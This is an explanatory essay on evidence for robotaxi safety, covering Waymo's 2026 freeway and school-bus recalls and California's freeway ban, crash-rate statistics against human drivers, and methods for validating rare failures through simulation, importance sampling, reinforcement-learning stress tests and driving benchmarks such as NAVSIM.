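By June, Koopman was arguing in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had three times kept driving after a quick fix, and that more incidents had followed each time. The fixes were for problems with school buses, floods and work zones. Koopman thinks the company should have taken cars off the road on 11 April, after the first entry in Phoenix, and doubts that anyone can track every hazard on the road well enough for a restriction to work.

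After the work-zone failures in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received notice of closures and responded to them. That remedy suits a ramp closure with a published schedule. But the cars that drove between cones a month later had reached the closed lanes by a different route, and for some of them the fault may have been in how they ranked hazards, which better notice of closures would not correct.

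Koopman also asks whether the trouble is a side effect of moving to end-to-end learning. The school-bus filing gives little support for this, because it describes a new predictor triggering a separate, older feature. Such interactions are a weakness of modular designs, although a single network could also regress after retraining.

### Why a quiet period is weak evidence

Waymo began updating its cars' software on 16 June 2026 and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, four days before it finished the update. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return of freeway service to late July, so the company probably brought it back in stages.

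A gradual return lets engineers see whether a fix works, but failures like these arrive in clusters. The 13 entries of April and May fell on only three days, presumably because many cars met the same closures. The strength of the test therefore depends on the number of confusing closures rather than the number of cars. Suppose a closure that defeats the software appears at random, once every three weeks on average. Even without a fix, the chance of a clean fortnight would be e^(−14/21), or about 51%, and the chance of 30 clean days would be about 24%.

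Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the filing for recall 26E086 lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. According to Tiền Phong, the cars in the first eight incidents failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, and could continue at high speed once inside.

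A lane closed by moving patrol cars is arguably a new problem, since the June update was about construction. The three entries on 9 November are harder to explain as a new problem, because those cars drove into a work zone marked with cones. Three days earlier, Waymo had narrowed the conditions for freeway driving to keep its cars away from closed lanes. It added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

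The cars entered closures 13 times before the fix and 11 times after it, so the update did not eliminate the problem. It may still have reduced the rate, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had extended freeway service to Austin in September. Nobody outside the company can work out whether the rate fell without a count of the closures that the cars passed correctly.

### The dates of the November incidents

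Accounts of the events behind California's freeway ban give two dates for what may be one incident. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), who said that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and that a Waymo met highway patrol cars running a traffic break, or rolling roadblock, the next day. The construction zone was on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Rivers and others report that the recall filing instead dates three construction-zone entries to 9 November.

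KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, dates the Burlingame entry to the previous week, which would fit 9 November. But it dates the 6 November traffic break to the same week, so the wording is probably loose.

The dates are compatible if there were two groups of three cars, one near Burlingame on 5 November and another on 9 November. The filing would then count the first group among its first eight incidents. But there may have been only one group, with a wrong date in one of the accounts, because it would be odd for the DMV to justify an 11 November order with three cars from 5 November and leave out three more from 9 November. Two groups is still the simpler reading because the DMV gives an explicit date. If the filing's date is right, the 6 November restriction failed within three days, whichever group the DMV meant.

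### California's freeway ban

The ban took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. It covers paid rides and driverless testing on every freeway in the state. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the entries of 18 May. It also cited the rolling roadblock on Interstate 280, where Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to get past. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

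To lift the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. Repairing only the latest fault would not meet this requirement, because a car could pass every test with cones and still fail behind a patrol car weaving across the lanes. The department will decide how much evidence is enough. Waymo can gather some of it on the freeways, because the ban still allows testing there with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

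As of 30 November, Waymo had no software remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways nationwide in the meantime. While it lasts, this restriction will prevent the cars from entering closed freeway lanes again, which the narrower limits of April and early November did not, but it makes trips longer for some passengers.

### The school-bus inquiry

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to determine whether Waymo's earlier school bus recall had worked. The query covers about 2,895 vehicles, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the date when Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

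The staged release could explain some of the five or more violations that the Austin schools counted after the supposed fix. Cars received the update between 5 and 17 November 2025, so a car that passed a bus on 14 November may still have been running the old software. The staged release cannot explain later violations, though. In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board said it was investigating Waymo cars that had illegally passed a stopped school bus in January, two months after the last car got the update.

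The update may have worked as designed and still left other ways for a car to pass a school bus illegally. In the case Senator Markey's office cited, the car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant, and no change to the predictor would have prevented that. A car might also fail to see a stop arm behind another vehicle. These failures look the same from outside the car, so a school district counts them together. An engineer who has fixed one cause may reasonably record the fault as closed. NHTSA's query concerns what happens on the street, which is a better measure of the risk to children crossing the road.

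BGR reports that Waymo has said the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. Even if Waymo's comparison is right, the autumn 2025 release made the cars worse than they had been in the summer.

The Austin school district had meanwhile asked the company not to operate when children were travelling to and from school. Like the freeway ban, this restriction would work regardless of what caused the violations.

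### Whether emergency scenes are edge cases

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a pattern of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system falls short as designed even when no part is broken, and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He told developers to direct resources to the problem immediately and to expect meetings with the agency by the end of the month.

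Waymo tends to attribute its failures to unusual situations. It had already described officers' hand signals at a collision as far outside its standard training data. In November, it attributed the closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances and called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. In a statement to Engadget, reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, it described both November recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology as it moves into more complex driving.

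Part of the disagreement is about whether to count emergency scenes per trip or across the whole fleet. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. If one trip in 10,000 passed an emergency scene, a passenger who rode once a day would meet one about every 27 years, while the fleet would meet about 50 a week. Such scenes would make up a tiny share of the training data, which helps explain why a learned model handles them badly, but they would not be rare for a city's fire department.

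The recalls also suggest that "edge case" is often the wrong diagnosis, because it implies that the car met something unfamiliar and needs more examples. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for the school buses but then made a wrong prediction about them, detected the flood but responded to it wrongly, and obeyed the officer's first signal but did not retain the command. More pictures of buses, floods and police officers would have done little to prevent these failures. Waymo's description fits the rolling roadblock better, since few drivers meet one often.

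NHTSA is drafting its first major safety guidance for automated-vehicle developers since 2017 and has started work on national performance standards for the vehicles, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. If the standards include emergency scenes, a company will have to show that its cars can handle them, even if they rarely appear in its data.

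## What road mileage can and cannot show

Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, yet they have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers do. How much this record proves depends on how rare the event in question is and how closely future driving will resemble past driving.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability of such a clean record is very close to e^(−λn). A high rate would make a clean record unlikely, so statisticians look for the rate at which its probability falls to 5%:

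e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a fleet drives n miles with no events, the 95% upper limit on its event rate is about 3/n per mile. After a million miles without an event, the limit is about three events per million miles. A fleet with a true rate of 3/n would still record no events about one time in 20.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This would be enough to claim only that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers, and stronger claims would take many more miles.

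| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

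Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would occur, on average, over 8.8 billion miles of driving.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection applies to the figures in the billions but not to the figure of 275 million. Exact formulas for small counts raise the 3 in the rule of three to 4.74 after one event and 6.30 after two, so a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles instead of 275 million.

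### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The approximate intervals below are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, with the human benchmark taken as exact.

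| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The top row represents about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious and marks it "unknown" until it has the report, so the count could rise.

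*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The researchers used the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. These reports include many minor crashes that an ordinary driver would never report, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes, 159 met or might have met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

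Those cars had driven 50 million miles. The comparison group was all human drivers in the same four urban areas (Atlanta was not yet included), who drove 222 billion miles. Both figures exclude freeways.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
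| Rear-ending another vehicle | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being rear-ended | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The cyclist figure comes from three crashes, which are too few to support a conclusion. Waymo's larger dataset has nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

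Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently between the cities, which could distort the overall figure. But weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there still gives a reduction of 67%. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues give human drivers there 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which would raise 1.27 to about 1.87. In Phoenix, the same correction accounts for almost the whole difference. The rest of the San Francisco gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues' human figures cover the whole urban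 area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense parts of the city where its cars drive most. The direction of the result is still much more certain than its size, because Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was 76% below even the lower benchmark.

Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

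Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Their result also applies only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### Whether the cars prevent deaths

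Waymo's mileage almost equals RAND's 275 million miles, but its record is not free of deaths. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the statistics for human drivers count crashes regardless of fault.

RAND's benchmark does not suit this comparison either, because it counts deaths on all American roads. Waymo counts how many of its own cars are in crashes, so the matching figure is the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but two cars have crashed. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about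 six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

If the motorcyclist's death was Waymo's only fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on its fatal-crash rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate. A second fatal crash would raise the limit to 2.3, above the human rate. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so its count of three could include one or two fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

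### What crash rates leave out

Crash rates leave out most of the failures behind the recent recalls because the cars hit nothing. A 40-minute delay can harm an ambulance patient more than a minor collision harms anyone, but neither Waymo's data nor police crash records count the delay. Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix because of work zones, yet *Data* reports that NHTSA's crash records contained no Waymo incidents there related to freeway construction.

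Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two vehicles behind it swerve into each other, the crash does not count. Police databases omit untouched vehicles too, so the omission applies to both sides of the comparison. But if robotaxis caused such crashes unusually often, these figures would not show it.

A better measure for school buses would be the share of stopped buses that the cars pass illegally. The rule of three also applies to encounters, so 3,000 correct stops in a row would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000. A large fleet could collect that evidence quickly. Tech Brew (2026) notes that trouble around school buses is so common that the industry does not class it as an edge case.

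### New software and new cities

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because each release alone would have too few crashes for a reliable comparison. The pooled rate can hide a bad release. Suppose an update doubles the injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over the next ten million miles, the cars would have about 13 such crashes instead of seven, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69.

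Engineers who examined the new release separately would probably notice the increase, since 13 or more crashes would happen by chance only about 2% of the time if the rate had not changed. They could not do the same for deaths, because ten million miles without a fatal crash gives an upper limit of 30 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. To say anything useful about deaths, they would have to assume that the new software is at least as safe as the old. That assumption calls for caution, because an update introduced the fault that led to the school-bus recall.

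New cities raise a similar problem. The five areas in Waymo's safety data get little snow, so neither the cars' record nor the human benchmark covers driving in it. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driverless operation in Denver, which gets a lot of snow. It also plans to launch in Munich and London. Londoners drive on the left, so the correct action at many junctions will differ from anything in the American record.

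Some evidence suggests that average safety does carry over. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Teoh and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found reductions of 64% in 2017 and 55% in 2024, so the benefit has lasted as the service has grown. But they warn that their result may not apply to future locations. A good average in five cities is weaker evidence about rare local situations, such as a snowplough working against the flow of traffic.

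### Disengagement counts

In tests of automated cars with a safety driver, a disengagement occurs whenever the driver takes over or the software hands back control. California has required companies to report these events each year, and journalists have often used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

That ranking is weak evidence about safety. Suppose two companies use identical software, but one tells its drivers to take over before every work zone and the other tells them to wait and see whether they need to. The cautious company will report more disengagements and probably have fewer crashes. A company can also improve its figure by testing on quiet roads. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse each takeover to work out whether the car would have crashed. This is more informative, but it relies on the company's own reconstruction.

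Some serious failures produce no disengagement. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, explains that a safety driver must know what normal behaviour looks like, notice a departure from it and still have time to act. If the car suddenly turns left into oncoming traffic, the driver may not have time. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash against the automation even if a supervisor had grabbed the wheel at the last moment, so that a late takeover would not remove the crash from the automation's record.

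Cars without a safety driver have no disengagements of this kind. Their nearest equivalent is a request for remote assistance, and the companies Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars make one.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A log of anomalies becomes more useful when engineers sort it by type. Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 anomalies, and 200 of them belong to types that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next anomaly will be of a new type is

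P(new) ≈ N₁/N = 200/1,000 = 20%

where N is the number of anomalies and N₁ the number of types seen exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

It works because an anomaly removed from the log at random can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its type would be missing from the other 999 only if that type appeared once in the log, which is true of 200 of the 1,000. The next anomaly therefore has about a one in five chance of being a new type. If the fleet logs an anomaly every 10,000 miles, it should at first meet a new type about every 50,000 miles.

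The estimate does not show what the new types will be or how dangerous they are. It also depends on how engineers define the categories. If they count a red hose and a yellow hose as different types, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The argument assumes that the next anomaly comes from the same mix as those in the log, so moving the cars to Denver would weaken it. The log also omits any anomaly that neither the software nor a person noticed.

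Koopman's slides use two hypothetical cases to show why unseen types of surprise matter. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average, and engineers fix every type that appears during a billion miles of testing. The last row adds the Good-Turing estimate for each case.

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one given type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
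| Types seen during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |
| Chance that the next surprise in testing is a new type | About 0% | About 99% |

In the right-hand case, the engineers fix about 1,000 types, but 99,000 remain, so the rate of surprises falls by only 1% even though every fix works perfectly. Before any fixes, the two fleets have the same rate of surprises. An observer could not distinguish them by mileage alone but could by their logs, because almost every entry in the right-hand fleet's log would be the only one of its type.

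Koopman does not claim that roads match the right-hand case, and puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in the slides. The example also assumes that each fix covers one type, but a detector that learns to avoid unknown objects in general could handle thousands. If each of the 1,000 fixes covered 50 types, half the surprises would disappear and the distance between the rest would double to two million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman agrees that generalising from observed events to classes of unusual situations will help, but warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may still not be enough if the tail is heavy.

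Waymo argues that its cars now meet many difficult situations regularly, and that its crash rates could not be so low if the cars handled them badly. This fairly answers the claim that a long tail makes the average crash rate meaningless, since that rate already includes the rare events the fleet has met. The heavy-tail argument instead concerns how much each further repair will improve the average. It is also a reason to have a fallback for surprises that no repair anticipated. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives that role to remote assistance, provided that companies get serious about how well it works.

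### How safety standards treat unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers functional insufficiencies. These are the design shortfalls that NHTSA's administrator described in the July 2026 letter about emergency scenes.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. A rolling roadblock is an unknown hazardous scenario if the car would drive past it and no engineer has thought of it. Once someone identifies the problem, the scenario is known but still hazardous. A software change or a limit on where the car may drive can then make it safe.

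Developers must reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. They can test the car's response to known scenarios directly. To address unknown ones, they look for new failures through road driving, varied scenarios and simulation, and compare the remaining risk with a target. The rule of three can convert that target into a test distance, so showing that a car has at most one dangerous failure per ten million miles would take 30 million miles without such a failure. In Koopman's right-hand case, a developer could find and fix 1,000 new scenarios and leave 99% of the risk in place, so the number of newly discovered scenarios is a poor measure of progress.

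The American safety organisation UL first published the standard UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, in 2020. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard sets no required mileage or crash rate. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider, and calls for an independent assessment of the argument.

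UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking the safety case against what happens on the road, because some hazards will still be unknown at release. Developers define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show that an assumption in the safety case is wrong. If the safety case assumes that cars stop for school buses, one suitable indicator is the number of illegal passes per 1,000 stopped buses. Tracking it can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Waymo traced the 2025 school-bus fault in much this way, but only after the faulty release had been on most of the fleet for weeks.

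## Testing rare events with simulation and benchmarks

Engineers would rather find faults like the one with school buses before release, in simulation or in tests on recorded scenes. Both can present rare events far more often than ordinary driving does, but a person or program has to choose them.

### Why plain simulation is slow

Plain simulation, or Monte Carlo testing, runs a driving system through many randomly drawn situations and counts the failures. If the true probability of failure is μ, the estimate from n independent runs has a relative standard error of

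√((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that means about 100 million runs. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the probability of failure, so safer systems take more runs to test.

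Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for the exaggeration. Let p(x) be the natural probability of situation x and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [1 if x_i fails, otherwise 0] · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

where the ratio p/q is the weight of each run. Suppose a crash happens only if one driver cuts in and another brakes hard, and each does so independently in one run out of 1,000. The crash then has a probability of one in a million. If the simulator makes each event happen in one run out of ten, the crash happens once in 100 runs, and each crash has a weight of (0.001/0.1)² = 1/10,000. About 10,000 runs now produce the 100 crashes needed, and the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000)/10,000, which is again one in a million.

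### How a bad choice gives false assurance

Arief and colleagues prove that a poorly chosen test distribution q can hide a danger. To put numbers on their example, let x describe how sharply a cyclist swerves, positive to the left and negative to the right, and let it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The car hits the cyclist if x is at least 4 or at most −3. The engineers know only about the collisions when the cyclist swerves left, so they centre q on x = 4.

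The true probability of a crash is 0.138%, mostly from swerves to the right. The test would estimate it at about 0.003%, which is 44 times too low. After 10,000 runs, the measured relative error would be only about 2%, so the engineers would have no reason to doubt the result. The estimator is still mathematically unbiased, because a crash on the right has some chance of appearing in the test. But such a crash would appear about once in 800 billion runs, with a weight that could reach 500 million or more.

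Arief and colleagues train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then sample around the most likely points in that region to get an upper limit on the risk. Their guarantee assumes that making conditions worse never turns a failure into a success. This assumption can fail in traffic, since a pedestrian who runs into the road faster may get clear of the car in time.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

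Engineers sometimes need an example of a failure more than an estimate of its probability. Adaptive stress testing trains an RL agent to control the surroundings of the system under test and cause the most likely failure it can find. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The search found several kinds of near mid-air collision, and the results became part of the system's certification case.

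Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The agent controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings. Its reward has three cases:

- At each step before a collision, it receives −log(1 + M), where M measures how far its action departs from the average.
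- At a collision, it receives 0.
- If the run ends without a collision, it receives −10,000, minus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

The large penalty pushes the agent to find a collision, and the penalty at each step steers it towards ordinary rather than bizarre behaviour. RL needed 800,000 to a million simulator steps per scenario. An older method that searches a tree of possible actions needed 1.9 million, 490 million and 1.6 billion steps in the three scenarios. However, the researchers had multiplied the older method's average by 100 to allow for unlucky runs.

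In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian walked into the car and was to blame, so engineers had nothing to fix. In the third, the car ignored a person approaching the kerb until they stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest searching only for collisions that are the car's fault, which would require a formal definition of fault. They already knew that their simple driving model ignored people outside the road, so the experiment shows that the search can find a known flaw but is weaker evidence that it would find an unknown one.

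### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to learn the test distribution for importance sampling. The surrounding vehicles normally behave like drivers in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in.

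The weights stay manageable if the network intervenes at only a few steps. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at every step, so a factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to about 14,000. A step the network leaves alone has a factor of exactly 1. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) also reports that earlier importance-sampling methods do not scale to long sequences of decisions. Its method adapts the sampling to the current state, and it gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives on four test systems.

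Liu and Feng use the term "curse of rarity" for the problem that most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning (RL) deletes those moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. In one experiment it removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary RL made no progress. In the full method, the reward penalises crashes with large weights, because these crashes add most to the variance of the estimate.

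The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Plain simulation | Dense RL | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
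| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400-metre highway, the car crashed once in about 310 tests instead of once in 6.3 million, which is 20,000 times as often. The number of tests needed fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights. In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track among virtual vehicles, so these tests cannot show whether its sensors would have detected real vehicles.

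When Feng and colleagues trained the network only on situations that its current policy produced, crashes became more frequent during training. But the finished test underestimated the crash rate and so gave false assurance. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

The accelerated tests gave the same crash rates as plain simulation, within the margin of error, but they can't test anything the simulation leaves out. Feng and colleagues varied vehicle movements and road shape, and left weather and temporary road changes for later work. A fire hose, for example, has zero probability in such a simulation, so no choice of weights can make it appear.

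### World models as simulators

Generative world models could supply some of the missing scenes. A world model learns from recordings to generate the sensor data that would come next, given the scene so far and the car's actions. Waymo announced one in February 2026, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera and lidar data together, including for events the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado. Neural rendering, a related technique, reconstructs a recorded scene and redraws it from new positions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes AlpaSim, a simulator that uses neural rendering to test driving models in closed loop on realistic images.

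Differences between generated and real scenes can make a driving system look worse or better than it is. A visual glitch may cause a crash that would not happen on the road. A generator trained mostly on ordinary driving may make a rare event too easy, for instance by keeping a police officer in full view the whole time. Wagner and colleagues warn that neural rendering is expensive and prone to visual artefacts, and that images from CARLA, an older simulator based on computer graphics, differ greatly from real ones. NVIDIA's tests of Alpamayo R1 left out the car's largest departures from the recorded path because the images were unreliable there.

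There is little evidence that simulated failures match real ones. Feng and colleagues checked their method against plain simulation, which doesn't show whether it matches crashes on real roads. A stronger check would run an old software release in simulations of events it had met on the road. Waymo could do this with the freeway closures of April and May 2026, including those its cars passed correctly. If the simulator is realistic, the old software should enter the same closures it entered on the road and avoid the others. Matching results would still be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for a tornado, because there is no real drive to compare.

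### Why open-loop scores mislead

Testing on recordings takes fewer resources than testing in simulation. An open-loop test gives the model a recorded scene, and engineers compare the path it proposes with the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what its sensors receive next.

The usual open-loop score is the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received the car's past path and current motion but no camera or lidar data. On nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used cameras. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) also removed the past path, leaving only the current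 motion and a driving command such as "turn left".

| Planner | Distance error | Paths with a collision | Paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and current motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and current motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

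The network without cameras matched two well-known planners on distance error and collisions. Li and colleagues explain that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, so its current motion predicts much of the path. When they gave VAD blank images, its perception failed completely but its planning scores barely changed. The last column shows that UniAD hit the road edge about half as often as the network without cameras, a difference that doesn't appear in the distance error.

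Distance would also be a poor measure at the fire. If the recorded driver followed the firefighter's signal through the oncoming lane, a model that stopped safely before the hose would have a large error. A model that passed half a metre closer to the firefighter than the driver did would have a small error but might hit them.

### What NAVSIM changes

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores the simulated consequences of a plan. It uses real recordings, and *FlowR2A* (2026) explains that it keeps only scenes where the car's past motion does not predict its future path. The model plans once, for four seconds, and other road users follow their recorded paths. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the score as

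NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. Violating either can reduce the whole score to zero. The other terms reward a safe time-to-collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP).

The simulator can penalise only the hazards in its data. If nobody marked the fire hose in the recording, a model that drives smoothly over it can score 100%, while one that stops safely and makes no progress scores (5 + 2)/12, or 58%. Xu and colleagues, who built Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset of difficult scenes, raise a similar objection about a flock of birds. They add that NAVSIM penalises leaving the road even when swerving onto the verge is the right response to an emergency.

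*BLUE* (2026) notes that errors also cannot compound in the original NAVSIM, because the model plans only once. A second version, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), partly addresses this by having the model plan again from synthetic images of the scene near where its first plan ended. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that some of these images show the view from a shifted or rotated car, so the model must handle positions outside its training distribution. In a comparison using 244 real and 4,164 synthetic views, the scores correlated strongly with those from a closed-loop simulator and took about a sixth of the computation.

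The second version adds checks on traffic lights and driving direction, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). This version also waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. This helps at the fire, where the driver had a good reason to use the oncoming lane.

### Rating several acceptable paths

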